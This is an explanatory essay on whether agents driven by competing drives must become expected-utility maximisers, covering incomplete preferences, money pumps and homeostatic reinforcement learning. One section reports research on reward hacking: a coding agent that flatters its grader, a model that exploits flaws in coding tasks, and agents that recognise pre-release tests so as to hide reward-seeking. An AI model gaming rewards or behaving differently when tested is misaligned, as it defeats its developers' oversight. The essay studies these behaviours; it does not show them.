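A fixed order of priority can violate Continuity. Suppose a robot prefers recharging to staying where it is, and staying where it is to being destroyed. Safety comes first in its program, so it will not accept any risk of destruction to reach a charger. Continuity requires it to accept a small enough risk. No ordinary utility function can produce the robot's refusal, because a finite penalty for destruction, multiplied by a small enough probability, is smaller than the benefit of recharging.

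Bales explains why this violation does not lead to a true money pump. The robot would pay a penny to remove a risk of destruction, whether that risk is 10%, 1% or 0.01%. The payment stays the same while the benefit shrinks towards nothing, which Bales calls "quasi-exploitability". But each penny buys a slightly lower risk, which the robot wants, so the robot does not suffer a guaranteed loss.

### Preferences that change with hunger

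An animal's preferences can look circular to an observer who doesn't know how hungry it is. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of energy by nightfall and has time for one more foraging trip. It can visit a steady patch that always yields 2 units, a risky patch that yields 4 units half the time, or a long-shot patch that yields 8 units a fifth of the time. The risky and long-shot patches otherwise yield nothing.

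| Present reserves | Survival chance, steady patch | Survival chance, risky patch | Survival chance, long-shot patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 6 units | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 units | 0% | 0% | 20% |

With 8 units of reserves, the animal chooses the steady patch over the risky one. With 6 units, it chooses the risky patch over the long shot. With 2 units, it chooses the long shot over the steady patch. Taken together, these choices suggest that it prefers steady to risky, risky to long-shot and long-shot to steady, although each choice gave it the best chance of surviving the night. The biologists Houston, McNamara and Steer showed in 2007 that animals that maximise their fitness can violate transitivity, and changes in reserves are one simple cause of apparent violations.

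The circle disappears if the observer describes outcomes by what the food does for the animal. Two units of energy save an animal that is two units short but not one that is eight units short, so the same food leads to different outcomes. This distinction is better justified than giving "delivering after charging under a lamp" its own utility, because the animal's reserves change the consequences of each option and the lamp doesn't. A single utility function, 1 for surviving and 0 for dying, explains all three choices and also predicts new ones, such as choosing the risky patch with reserves of 7 units.

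An agent can still lose money for nothing even when its hunger is taken into account. Suppose it holds a water voucher and pays a penny to exchange it for a food voucher whenever it is hungrier than it is thirsty, then pays to change it back when it becomes thirstier. Each payment buys something it needs if it then uses the voucher, but if it never uses one, it has paid repeatedly to end up with the voucher it started with. A food voucher's value to the agent depends on how hungry it is when it uses the voucher, so its hunger at the time of each exchange gives it no reason to pay.

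*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) gives a general method for modelling preferences that depend on the past. A traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Splitting New York into two states, one for each route, removes the inconsistency. However, the traveller cannot move directly between these two states, and so never chooses between them. Wentworth concludes that hidden internal variables often lead to incomplete preferences.

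### Drives with vetoes

Vetoes give a drive system incomplete preferences more directly. Suppose an animal switches depots only if the new one has more food or more water, and no less of either.

| Depot | Food | Water |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| A+ | 5 | 2 |
| A− | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |

The animal will not move from depot A to depot B, because hunger blocks a move that loses food, or from B to A, because thirst blocks a move that loses water.

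The animal has what Thornley calls a "preferential gap" between A and B, which is different from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose either pot once it contains an extra dollar, but the animal at B still refuses to move when A improves to A+. Any preferential gap violates Completeness. No utility function over the depots fits the animal's preferences, because if having no preference meant equal utility, A and A+ would both have the same utility as B, yet the animal prefers A+ to A.

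Forcing a choice can easily hide a gap in an agent's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values for this reason. People have to name a preference between every pair of alternatives, so a fully rational person who cannot compare two of them may appear to choose irrationally. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* defines the lack of a preference as choosing between two options at random. If an agent chooses randomly, an observer can test for a gap by improving one option slightly and offering the pair again. An indifferent agent will now always take the improved option, while an agent with a gap may go on choosing at random.

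The animal with vetoes behaves like a committee whose members must all agree to a change. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options, though it may need many members. Nau obtained a related result for choices under uncertainty in *The shape of incomplete preferences*. If Completeness is removed from Anscombe and Aumann's standard axioms, an agent's preferences correspond to a set of expected utilities instead of a single one.

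### Thornley's argument

Writers on AI safety have often cited theorems as showing that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none of them states this. Even the complete class theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, so the usual conclusion needs a separate argument that agents with incomplete preferences are liable to choose dominated strategies.

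The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump that might provide it. In the example of the depots, an agent can move from A to B, and then from B to A−. It has no preference between A and B or between B and A−, so it might make both moves and end up with 3 units of food when it could have kept 4, with the same amount of water. If it tosses a coin whenever it has no preference and remembers nothing, this happens a quarter of the time.

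Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that has traded A for B remembers the trade and keeps B when offered A−, which is worse than A. It has no preference between B and A−, so by its own standards it loses nothing by keeping B.

Thornley proves that the policy never forces the agent to act against a preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can work backwards from the end of the sequence. An agent that lacks that knowledge or foresight may still take a loss, but Thornley would blame its ignorance rather than its preferences.

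A commenter on Thornley's essay found a case in which the policy leads to a bad choice. Suppose an agent turns down X for a gamble that looks better, the gamble goes badly, and someone then offers the agent a slightly worse version of X. The agent should accept the offer, but the policy rules it out. Thornley agreed and limited the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since turning down X.

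Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences compel it to take the loss. It assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen. Thornley replies that, whether or not this is a good standard of rationality, it does not describe every possible machine, since an engineer can build one that remembers the options it refused and chooses accordingly.

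### The single-sweetening example

Another remedy, which requires no memory, is for the agent to switch only when it strictly prefers the new option. The animal with vetoes behaves this way. It never leaves A for B, so nobody can lead it to A−. In 2019, Wentworth used this rule to argue that an agent with incomplete preferences need not waste anything.

With a different last offer, this rule makes the animal with vetoes miss a gain. The animal starts at A and can move to B, and from B to A+. It refuses the first move because it would lose food, so it stays at A with 4 units of food, when A+ would have given it 5 and the same amount of water. It loses nothing it already had, but it misses an improvement acceptable to both its drives. Thornley raises this example, which philosophers call single-sweetening, against Wentworth's rule.

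Thornley's own policy does not by itself prevent the loss in this example. It forbids choosing options worse than those already turned down, and an agent that settles for A at the first step has not yet turned anything down. To avoid the loss, the agent must look ahead, see that it can reach A+, and reject the plan of staying at A.

A robot with an ordinary drive system responds only to its present needs and cues, so it does not record the options it has refused or anticipate future offers. If the system chooses by a weighted sum, it needs neither ability, because its preferences are complete. A drive system with vetoes needs both abilities to avoid dominated choices in general, so the designer has to add them.

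### Replies to Thornley

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum where the essay appeared, objected to its title. He argued that the cited results are theorems about coherence, even if their assumptions do not always hold. He compared the essay to denying that impossibility theorems about voting exist because some voting systems do not meet their assumptions. Thornley replied that people may use the name "coherence theorem" as they like, but that no theorem supports the claim that every non-maximiser risks dominated choices, a point that Habryka's objection does not refute.

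Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing theorem in a comment. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with, and he took this to establish Transitivity. For Completeness, he proposed that when the agent cannot compare two options, we swap one for the other in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, since the agent has no reason to object. In his view, adding the complete class theorem would then give the desired result.

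Thornley answered that the first step rules out only circles of strict preference, while Transitivity requires more. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C violates Transitivity without having circular preferences. The second step fails because an agent that remembers what it has refused has a reason to object to some swaps.

Another commenter raised a problem with the gap between A and C. An agent offered a free choice between the two might take C, then pay a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A, which it could have had for nothing. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would expect the later offers and take A at once. The commenter pointed out that, oddly, this agent would pay a penny for A to avoid the later offers, yet might choose C even when A was free if nobody were going to make those offers. Thornley was inclined to call this behaviour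 irrational but noted that the agent does not end up with a dominated result in either situation.

Yudkowsky also objected that an agent can choose badly by passing up free money, even if no one takes money from it. This objection is fair against any defence that considers only exploitation, and the single-sweetening example shows that it applies to an agent with vetoes.

Other replies concern behaviour. Charlie Steiner suggested that an agent that remembers its refusals may look from the outside as if it has complete preferences, and Lucius Bushnaq argued that decision theory is only about what the agent does. Thornley accepted that an agent that has chosen A over B must then treat A as better than a worse version of B. The agent can still lack a preference between A and B, but after enough varied choices, any gaps in its preferences might no longer affect its behaviour.

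Thornley also argued that behaviour alone does not show whether an agent's choices are dominated, because that depends on what its preferences are about. Suppose an agent pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. It is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it enjoys the sequence of trades. Bales, who is interested in modelling what AI systems do rather than how they decide, suspects that the money pump for Completeness works for that purpose, but does not argue this in detail.

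Decision theorists outside this debate often accept incomplete preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that many of them require only that the gaps in an agent's preferences could be filled consistently. The animal with vetoes meets this condition, because scoring the depots with any positive weights on food and water would give a complete ranking that agrees with every preference the animal already has.

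### Choosing between whole plans

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned the idea behind Thornley's policy into a formal rule with proofs. The rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans, which specify what the agent will do at every later point. The agent keeps the plans that are acceptable when it chooses, then rejects any that another of these plans beat at an earlier stage. In the depot examples, the agent rejects ending at A− and rejects staying at A when it can reach A+, but it may still stop at B.

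Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and reasons backwards from the end never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about future events. The proof requires only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full Transitivity. So incomplete preferences do not by themselves lead to dominated choices, at least for an agent that can list its plans and compare them. A drive system that listed and compared its plans would have become a planner with several utilities.

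In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) reach a less favourable conclusion about agents with vetoes and withdraw Wentworth's 2019 claim. They imagine two people, David and John, who share a pizza and receive random offers to exchange it, which either can veto.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

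John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. They may therefore keep the mushroom pizza when two trades would have brought them pepperoni, as in the single-sweetening example.

Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which John lets exchanges of mushroom for anchovy go through with some probability, and David does the same for exchanges of anchovy for pepperoni. The two probabilities are set so that anchovy stays as common as before. If each kind of exchange happens ten more times, the pair have ten fewer mushroom pizzas and ten more pepperoni, and each of them gains 10 units of utility. The contract fills the gap in the pair's preferences, and Wentworth and Lorell argue that any group in this position has an incentive to make such contracts until it becomes a single utility maximiser. In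 a drive system, the designer could do the same by replacing absolute vetoes with suitable exchange rates.

Wentworth and Lorell present their result as a sketch and list its weak points. They assume that both parties to the contract have the same beliefs about future offers. The parties also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is strange for people but reasonable for a machine whose designer does the thinking in advance. Their result is compatible with Petersen's because their two parties accept or refuse each exchange separately, whereas Petersen's agent compares whole plans.

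Gambles raise a further problem for agents with gaps. Suppose a coin toss decides how two closed boxes are filled. On heads, the left box contains A+ (5 food, 2 water) and the right box contains B (2 food, 4 water). On tails, the left box contains B with an extra unit of water (2 food, 5 water) and the right box contains A (4 food, 2 water). Whichever way the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. Yet the left box offers an even chance of A+ or the improved B, while the right box offers an even chance of A or B, so the left box averages 3.5 units each of food and water and the right box averages 3.

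A program that applies its vetoes separately to heads and tails has no preference between the boxes, while one that applies them to the averages takes the left box. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that rationality requires taking the left box in such cases. The vetoes don't specify which method to use, so the designer has to decide whether the program applies them to each outcome or to the averages.

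Petersen and Wentworth also disagree about how long the gaps last in practice. Petersen imagines a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but its original choice was still arbitrary. If an agent later meets options it had never considered, its past refusals can settle some choices it would once have made arbitrarily. But Petersen proves that if the agent's options fall into separate groups that it cannot compare with each other, at least one option from each group stays open to arbitrary choice.

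Wentworth replied that safety depends on what the agent does after it has picked a plan. From then on, the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete, because it filled all the gaps at the start. Both descriptions fit the mule. Its preferences don't reveal which way it will go before it sets off, but once it is walking towards the hay, an observer can predict the rest by treating it as a mule that prefers hay.

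## Whether capable agents are pushed towards expected utility

Petersen's proof applies to agents that compare whole plans, which few drive systems do. Most act on the needs and cues of the moment, so they may waste time, energy or money that their designers wanted them to save. Omohundro and Yudkowsky have argued that such waste will disappear as artificial agents become more capable, leaving agents that behave like expected-utility maximisers. If they are right, drive systems are for simple machines, and designers cannot count on keeping them in advanced ones.

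### The argument from waste

Omohundro starts with systems that act in the world to achieve goals. He observes that someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Yudkowsky repeats this example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* and adds one without circular preferences. A hospital administrator has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A $100,000 dialysis machine saves three lives, while a $1 million liver transplant saves one child.

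If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he saves one life with a million dollars that could have saved 30. He avoids mistakes like this only if his choices are consistent with a single price per life, though he need not have any price in mind. That means he accepts every option that costs less per life, unless it exceeds his remaining budget, and rejects every option that costs more.

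The argument about advanced AI generalises from such cases:

1. If an agent's choices fit no utility function, some series of choices will cost it things it values and give it nothing in return.
2. Developers, competitors or the agent itself will remove such losses from a highly capable agent.
3. A highly capable agent will therefore behave as if it were maximising expected utility.
4. Knowing this helps people predict what the agent will do.

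Bales examines a similar argument about AI systems that roughly match people across scientific, economic, political and other mental tasks. He rejects each of its premises as stated but finds a weaker version of each that may be true.

Apart from Thornley's doubts about Completeness, the opening step has the problem that nobody has a money pump for Continuity. The nearest thing to one is an agent that keeps paying a fixed price for ever smaller reductions in risk, and one could reply that capable agents will stop doing this too. Bales doubts this. An AI might give infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people, and it would then pay something to avoid any chance of that suffering. A swindler who promised it an infinite benefit for £100 still couldn't easily exploit it, because it would have to consider whether the £100 had a better chance of producing that benefit elsewhere.

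Another repair is to drop the Continuity axiom. The resulting mathematical model rules out less behaviour, so it is less useful for prediction. Under this model, an agent that never wastes anything could still have a strict priority such as "safety first", which is a feature of drive systems.

### Utility without goals

Even if the argument succeeds up to its third step, it may show very little. Any policy maximises some utility function over histories, so every agent behaves like a maximiser. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah imagines an agent that predicts the future as accurately as an intelligent agent would but never uses its predictions when it acts. Its behaviour fits a utility function, but it pursues no goal. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but that conclusion depends on facts about the people who build AI, which coherence theorems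 don't establish.

The same point weakens the common fear that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. If the function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, a small error might do no more than give a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs a toe. The fear makes sense only if the function is wrong about something broad, such as what people care about.

Bales accepts that the argument needs some restriction on the utility function. One possible restriction is that capable agents will have simple utility functions, perhaps because these are easier to compute. An agent that values every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many, would have reasons to survive and gather resources, as Omohundro predicted. But this prediction depends largely on the assumption of simple goals, so little follows from consistency alone.

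Grace (2021) defends a weaker conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She agrees that consistency does not rule out any behaviour, but argues that it can make some behaviour more likely. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the $5 membership gave.

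An observer could describe the program as preferring to accept offers, and its choices would then be consistent. But suppose it contains one preference for saving money and another for better memberships, and weighs them differently in each comparison. By those preferences, it loses money and gains nothing. Anyone who maintains the program then has a reason to change it, and so does the program itself if it can detect the loss.

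Grace also compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the view, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, so their car is more likely to drive off later. The corridor agent that stalls between its goal and a hazard is like the second car. A designer who reads its program will see an unmet need and try to fix it, even though an observer could say that the agent wants to stand exactly where it is.

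Grace expects such repairs to keep what an agent cares about and remove the conflict. An agent that is indifferent between one red ball and anything from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve blue balls per red ball than to start wanting something unrelated. It will then pursue balls with less waste, which makes it look more goal-directed. This is plausible, but Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure towards consistency is. After hundreds of thousands of years, people still choose inconsistently in the Allais problem, a pair of choices between gambles in which many of them violate Independence.

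A simple drive system may also have nothing that counts as a preference. Grace concedes that coherence arguments do not obviously apply to such a system, but its owner's preferences can have a similar effect. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the machine then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they could have done better. Grace gives three ways the pressure towards consistency could act: the agent may reform itself, the process that produces it may favour consistency, or consistent agents may outcompete it.

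### Drive systems that rewrite themselves

Early versions of the argument relied heavily on self-modification, since a program can edit its code more easily than people can edit their brains. In 2008 the AI researcher Richard Loosemore objected that Omohundro had assumed one kind of design, in which explicit goals sit at the top of a stack and generate subgoals. Loosemore favoured a system steered by many diffuse urges and constraints at once. He argued that self-improvement in such a system could be one tendency among many, as it is in people, who generally try to improve themselves without obsessing over it.

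A correspondent replied that every such system has a utility function, which is the weighted sum of its urges and constraints. Any system that optimises itself must optimise something, so it would first have to work out this function. The correspondent granted that Loosemore's design was safer without a mechanism for optimising the whole system, which could become a single point of failure, but argued that both evolution and the system's users would favour adding one. The correspondent also accepted that the urge to improve would never be absolute, though it would tend to grow because it leads to success.

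A drive system needs some standard for judging changes to itself, and its own pressures cannot provide one. For example, a delivery robot might have a pressure of 0.30 to charge and 0.45 to deliver. If it multiplies the weights on both drives by ten, the pressures become 3.0 and 4.5, but it still chooses to deliver. A robot that rated its own designs by total pressure would count this as an improvement and keep raising its weights forever. It needs an outside measure, such as deliveries completed minus a penalty for breakdowns.

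The weighted sum of the robot's urges is not that measure, because no useful utility function over deliveries and flat batteries matches how the robot responds to the lamp. The robot would have to choose such a function, and a penalty of either 2 or 10 for a flat battery might be reasonable. Grace similarly doubts that there is always a right way to correct inconsistent preferences.

Choosing a measure would not turn the robot into an explicit maximiser either. It could try a battery weight of 1 for one week and 2 for the next, keep whichever gave the better result, and continue to choose actions by the pressures of its drives. Bryson improved Edmund similarly, by comparing average scores over hundreds of lives, and Edmund remained a drive system. A self-improving robot would remove its drives only if it found that predicting outcomes worked better than any adjustment of the weights, by enough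 to justify the extra computation.

An inconsistent agent might even have a reason to stay as it is. The robot that chooses by majority vote prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose it could replace itself with a successor that ranks A first, B second and C third. The successor would pay to exchange C for A, but the original prefers C to A, so by the original's standards the successor would be paying for a worse outcome. Bales uses a cycle like this to argue that an agent can leave itself worse off by its own standards if it makes itself consistent. The argument assumes that the original cares about the outcomes regardless of which machine brings them about.

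Loosemore also denied Omohundro's prediction that a drive system would necessarily protect its present desires. People can consider rewiring themselves to enjoy something they have no desire for, perhaps as an experiment. The correspondent answered that curiosity would then be the stronger goal. Even so, an agent whose goals can replace one another this way need not settle on a fixed utility function, because each change alters the standard by which it judges the next.

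### Selection by training

Developers now produce most advanced agents by training, much of which is reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever internal computations led to rewarded actions. For example, a cleaning robot might contain a circuit that triggers a grab whenever litter appears in the middle of its view. If grabbing litter earns reward, training gives the circuit more influence. The behavioural selection model predicts an AI's motives from this process. *Physics of RL* summarises the model as the claim that a pattern of thought that correlates with high reward will increase during training.

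Suppose a coding agent is rewarded for passing tests and for getting high marks from another AI that grades its code. Any of three kinds of motivation could lead it to earn the highest possible reward. It could seek reward for its own sake. It could seek reward so that training preserves a long-term aim, such as gaining influence. Or it could have what proponents of the model call an optimal kludge, a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests, writing tidy code and flattering the grader, in just the right proportions.

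A kludge resembles a drive system in that each motive affects behaviour only in some situations, several can influence the same choice, and none has to represent the total reward. The resemblance is imperfect because some of the motives may involve predicting consequences, while others are fixed habits or prohibitions. Anthropic researchers have produced a model whose motives depend on the situation in this way. It exploits flaws in coding tasks but behaves well in ordinary conversation.

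All three kinds of agent earn the same reward in training, so reward alone does not determine which kind training produces. Kludges are faster, because a habit needs no reasoning about what the grader will reward. Training also favours kludges because it starts from a model that already has many habits and stops long before behaviour is optimal. However, a kludge does badly in a new environment for which it has no suitable motive. An agent with a more general aim can work out what to do there, and training then strengthens that aim.

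The variety of training therefore matters. Suppose developers can run 1,000 practice episodes and a narrow habit takes 50 episodes to learn. With five environments, each gets 200 episodes, more than enough to learn a narrow habit, but with 100 environments, each gets only ten, and no narrow habit develops fully. A general strategy that carries over completely from one environment to another benefits from all 1,000 episodes in both cases.

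*Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model of this idea. On each attempt at a task, the AI either reasons about its reward or uses task-specific skills. Each approach improves faster the more the AI uses it, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others. With a single environment, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves quickly enough to catch up. With more environments, it can come to dominate even if the AI very rarely used it at first. The rarer it was, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

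This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills do. The model also assumes that improving one approach does not improve the other, which the essay calls unrealistic. A reader commented on the essay that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, probably carries over very well too. Varied training may therefore favour general abilities without favouring a general goal.

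Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several models and training methods. They argue that such measurements would give researchers a common basis for testing the mostly qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject.

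Experiments on actual models have given mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one the preferences of its grader and of another authority, such as its users or the law. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji tried to repeat this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Both experiments compared different amounts of reinforcement learning, so neither shows whether the variety of that training matters.

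An agent that compares actions by how much reward they will bring is much closer to an explicit maximiser than a kludge is. But training can remove only the inconsistencies that affect the agent's results in training. An agent might choose consistently in every environment its developers use and still have circular preferences about things it has never encountered. Developers also test models before release, and they may reject a model that does something harmful to get a reward in a test. This selects against agents that seek reward openly, but not against those clever enough to recognise the test.

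### Exploitation by others

In the usual money pump, somebody has to offer the harmful trades. Bales notes that an exploiter must know about the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to do so. For example, people who have no rare minerals to trade cannot exploit an agent with circular preferences about those minerals. If such an exploiter is unlikely ever to appear, the agent gains little by making its preferences non-circular.

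Consistent preferences are also a poor defence against most real exploitation. Fraudsters use false information, skilled investors use superior knowledge and states use military threats. These methods work even on a perfect expected-utility maximiser, so an adversary who can't money-pump an agent can try them instead. Bales adds that democracies can have circular preferences as governments change, with one preferring X to Y, the next Y to Z and a third Z to X. Yet democracies survive in a competitive world, so either circular preferences do them little harm or something else makes up for it.

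AI agents may be more exposed to exploitation than governments, because someone who obtained an agent's source code could run copies of it to search for a series of trades that it would accept at a loss. The owner of a widely used shopping agent would then have a strong reason to remove its circular preferences, at least among goods that people can buy and sell. A drive system in a warehouse would not face this pressure, because nobody offers it trades.

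Inconsistent choices can cause losses even when nobody exploits them. The dithering animal spends most of its time walking between food and water, and Robert's bad budget leads to more deaths. Such losses give designers a reason to fix the inconsistencies that ordinary events bring out. The dithering animal, for instance, needs only a switching margin and can keep its drives.

### The cost of consistency

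Consistency takes computation, and the amount grows quickly with the number of things an agent has to consider. Suppose a robot has ten needs, each measured on a five-level scale. A table giving the best action for every combination of levels would have 5¹⁰ entries, or about 9.8 million. Ten separate drives that each store one pressure per level need only 50 numbers. If the robot has room for 1,000 numbers, the full table will not fit, and a set of competing drives may be the best program that does. Ten times the memory would not solve this, because each additional need makes the table five times larger.

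Similarly, the biologist Adi Livnat and the computer scientist Nicholas Pippenger showed mathematically in 2006 that, when computation is limited, an optimal brain can consist of agents in conflict with one another, even if the brain as a whole serves a single purpose. Internal conflict is therefore not always a fault that further improvement would remove. A designer who compared every program that fits in the robot's memory and picked the one with the highest expected utility might end up with a drive system, in which case the robot would not compute expected utility itself.

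An agent that only behaves like a maximiser faces the same problem, because to always choose as a maximiser would, its program would have to contain a solution to the same calculation in some form. Bales reports this argument but does not think it decisive. An agent can use a coarser description of the world, approximate the calculation, or limit its consistency to the situations it is likely to meet. Each makes the task easier but leaves some inconsistency. Bales also points out that work spent on making an agent's preferences consistent could instead go into teaching it about, say, financial markets, which might protect it better.

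Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder. Psychologists have observed that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms of expected utility than people do. This may be because people draw finer distinctions and care about more of them, which creates more opportunities for conflict. Bales does not consider this decisive, but takes it as a reason to doubt that agents must become less exploitable as they develop.

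Yudkowsky agrees that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but replies that people may be unable to see the remaining mistakes of a machine far more intelligent than they are, so it will still look consistent to them. This changes the claim from one about the machine to one about an observer's best guess. It also applies only to mistakes that people cannot detect. Anyone watching the delivery robot can switch the lamp on and off and see its choice change, and a developer with access to a more capable agent's program might find similar faults that its behaviour does not reveal.

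### When drives would last

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace also wrote, lists conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences. The losses it can realistically expect must be large enough to deserve attention. The agent must also treat these losses as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing money is good because it agreed to every trade.

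A robot vacuum cleaner with fixed drives meets none of these conditions. It keeps no record of its choices, wastes at most a few minutes on a bad one and cannot rewrite its program. The only pressure towards expected utility comes from its manufacturer, who will replace the drives with a planner if customers would pay enough for the improvement, but will keep them if better weights get the floors nearly as clean.

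A program that trades shares is at the other extreme. It handles large sums, records every transaction and may retrain each night on its profits, while rivals look for patterns they can exploit. Drives that make it buy and sell the same shares at a loss would not last long. Its consistency might still be limited to the markets it trades in, because nothing would penalise inconsistent preferences elsewhere.

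An agent that works in many unfamiliar settings would come under pressure to predict outcomes, since its designers cannot supply a drive for every case. It might still keep drives for situations that recur often and leave little time for thought, such as avoiding a collision. Its makers could also protect some drives by storing their weights where neither the agent nor its training can change them. If the protected drives wasted resources, competitors without them would gain an advantage.

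This argument is weaker against a strict priority. Suppose the trading program's makers forbid it to take any risk of exceeding a borrowing limit, whatever the possible profit. The firm may miss some good opportunities, but nobody has found a series of trades in which following the rule guarantees a loss.

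## Drives used as the reward of a learning agent

A designer can keep an agent's drives and still have it act on consequences by using the drives only to measure success. A learning program then finds the actions that improve the measure. Such an agent walks towards food because doing so has reduced its hunger in the past, rather than because food is in view.

### Reward as a reduction in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a model of this kind to explain how animals learn to look after their bodies. They combine all the animal's deviations from its set points into one total drive:

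D(*h*) = (Σ |*h*ᵢ* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

Here *h*ᵢ is the present level of a variable such as blood sugar, *h*ᵢ* is its set point, and *n* and *m* are constants, with *n* larger than *m* and both above 1. The homeostatic reward at each step is the reduction in total drive:

r = D(*h*ₜ) − D(*h*ₜ₊₁)

Suppose *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, and one mouthful raises an animal's energy by 0.1. The reward for that mouthful depends on the animal's condition.

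| Hunger | Thirst | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.253 | 0.250 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The same mouthful of food gives three times as much reward at a hunger of 0.5 as at 0.2, and a strong thirst cuts that reward to about a tenth. An animal that is already full gets a negative reward for eating, because a surplus is also a deviation under the formula.

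A learning algorithm uses these rewards to estimate the value of each action, including actions whose benefits come only later, so the agent can act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which researchers gave rats a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, showing that they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

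Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with a simulated learner that could respond to the cue or do nothing. When the cue appears, the animal's temperature is still normal and its need is zero, so a drive system that used Khan's rule would do nothing.

The learner can also be slow to notice a change. Suppose a lever press that used to deliver 1 gram of food now delivers 0.125 grams. Keramati and Gutkin predict that the animal will wait its usual time before pressing, find the meal too small, and then press in a burst until it reaches its set point. A system that presses whenever its energy falls below the set point would switch to a faster steady rate without a burst.

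### The ceiling on total reward

Adding up the rewards over an episode of *T* steps gives

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

In the sum of the rewards, every drive value except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If an animal's drive goes from 0.25 to 0.16, up to 0.36 and down to 0.04, its rewards are 0.09, −0.20 and 0.32. They add up to 0.21, which is 0.25 − 0.04.

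A drive cannot be negative, so an agent's total reward can never exceed its starting drive. An agent that begins with a drive of 0.25 can collect at most 0.25, no matter how long it lives or how much it eats. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) applies the same reward to agents that might help one another, but multiplies it by a constant, which multiplies the maximum total by the same constant.

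The limit on total reward depends on subtracting reward whenever the drive rises. If a designer rewarded each meal but subtracted nothing as hunger grew between meals, the agent could collect unlimited reward by repeatedly getting hungry and eating.

Because increases and decreases in drive cancel, two agents that start and finish with the same drives earn the same total reward, even if one of them nearly starved in between. Keramati and Gutkin compare the drive to a walker's height on a hill, with the set point at the bottom. Climbs and descents cancel, so the total doesn't depend on how long the walker spent at the bottom.

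Discounting fixes this by making early relief worth more than late relief. With a discount γ below 1, the total becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_T₋₁) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

When future rewards are discounted, every drive along the way reduces the agent's total reward, so the agent gains by reaching its set point quickly and staying there. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards.

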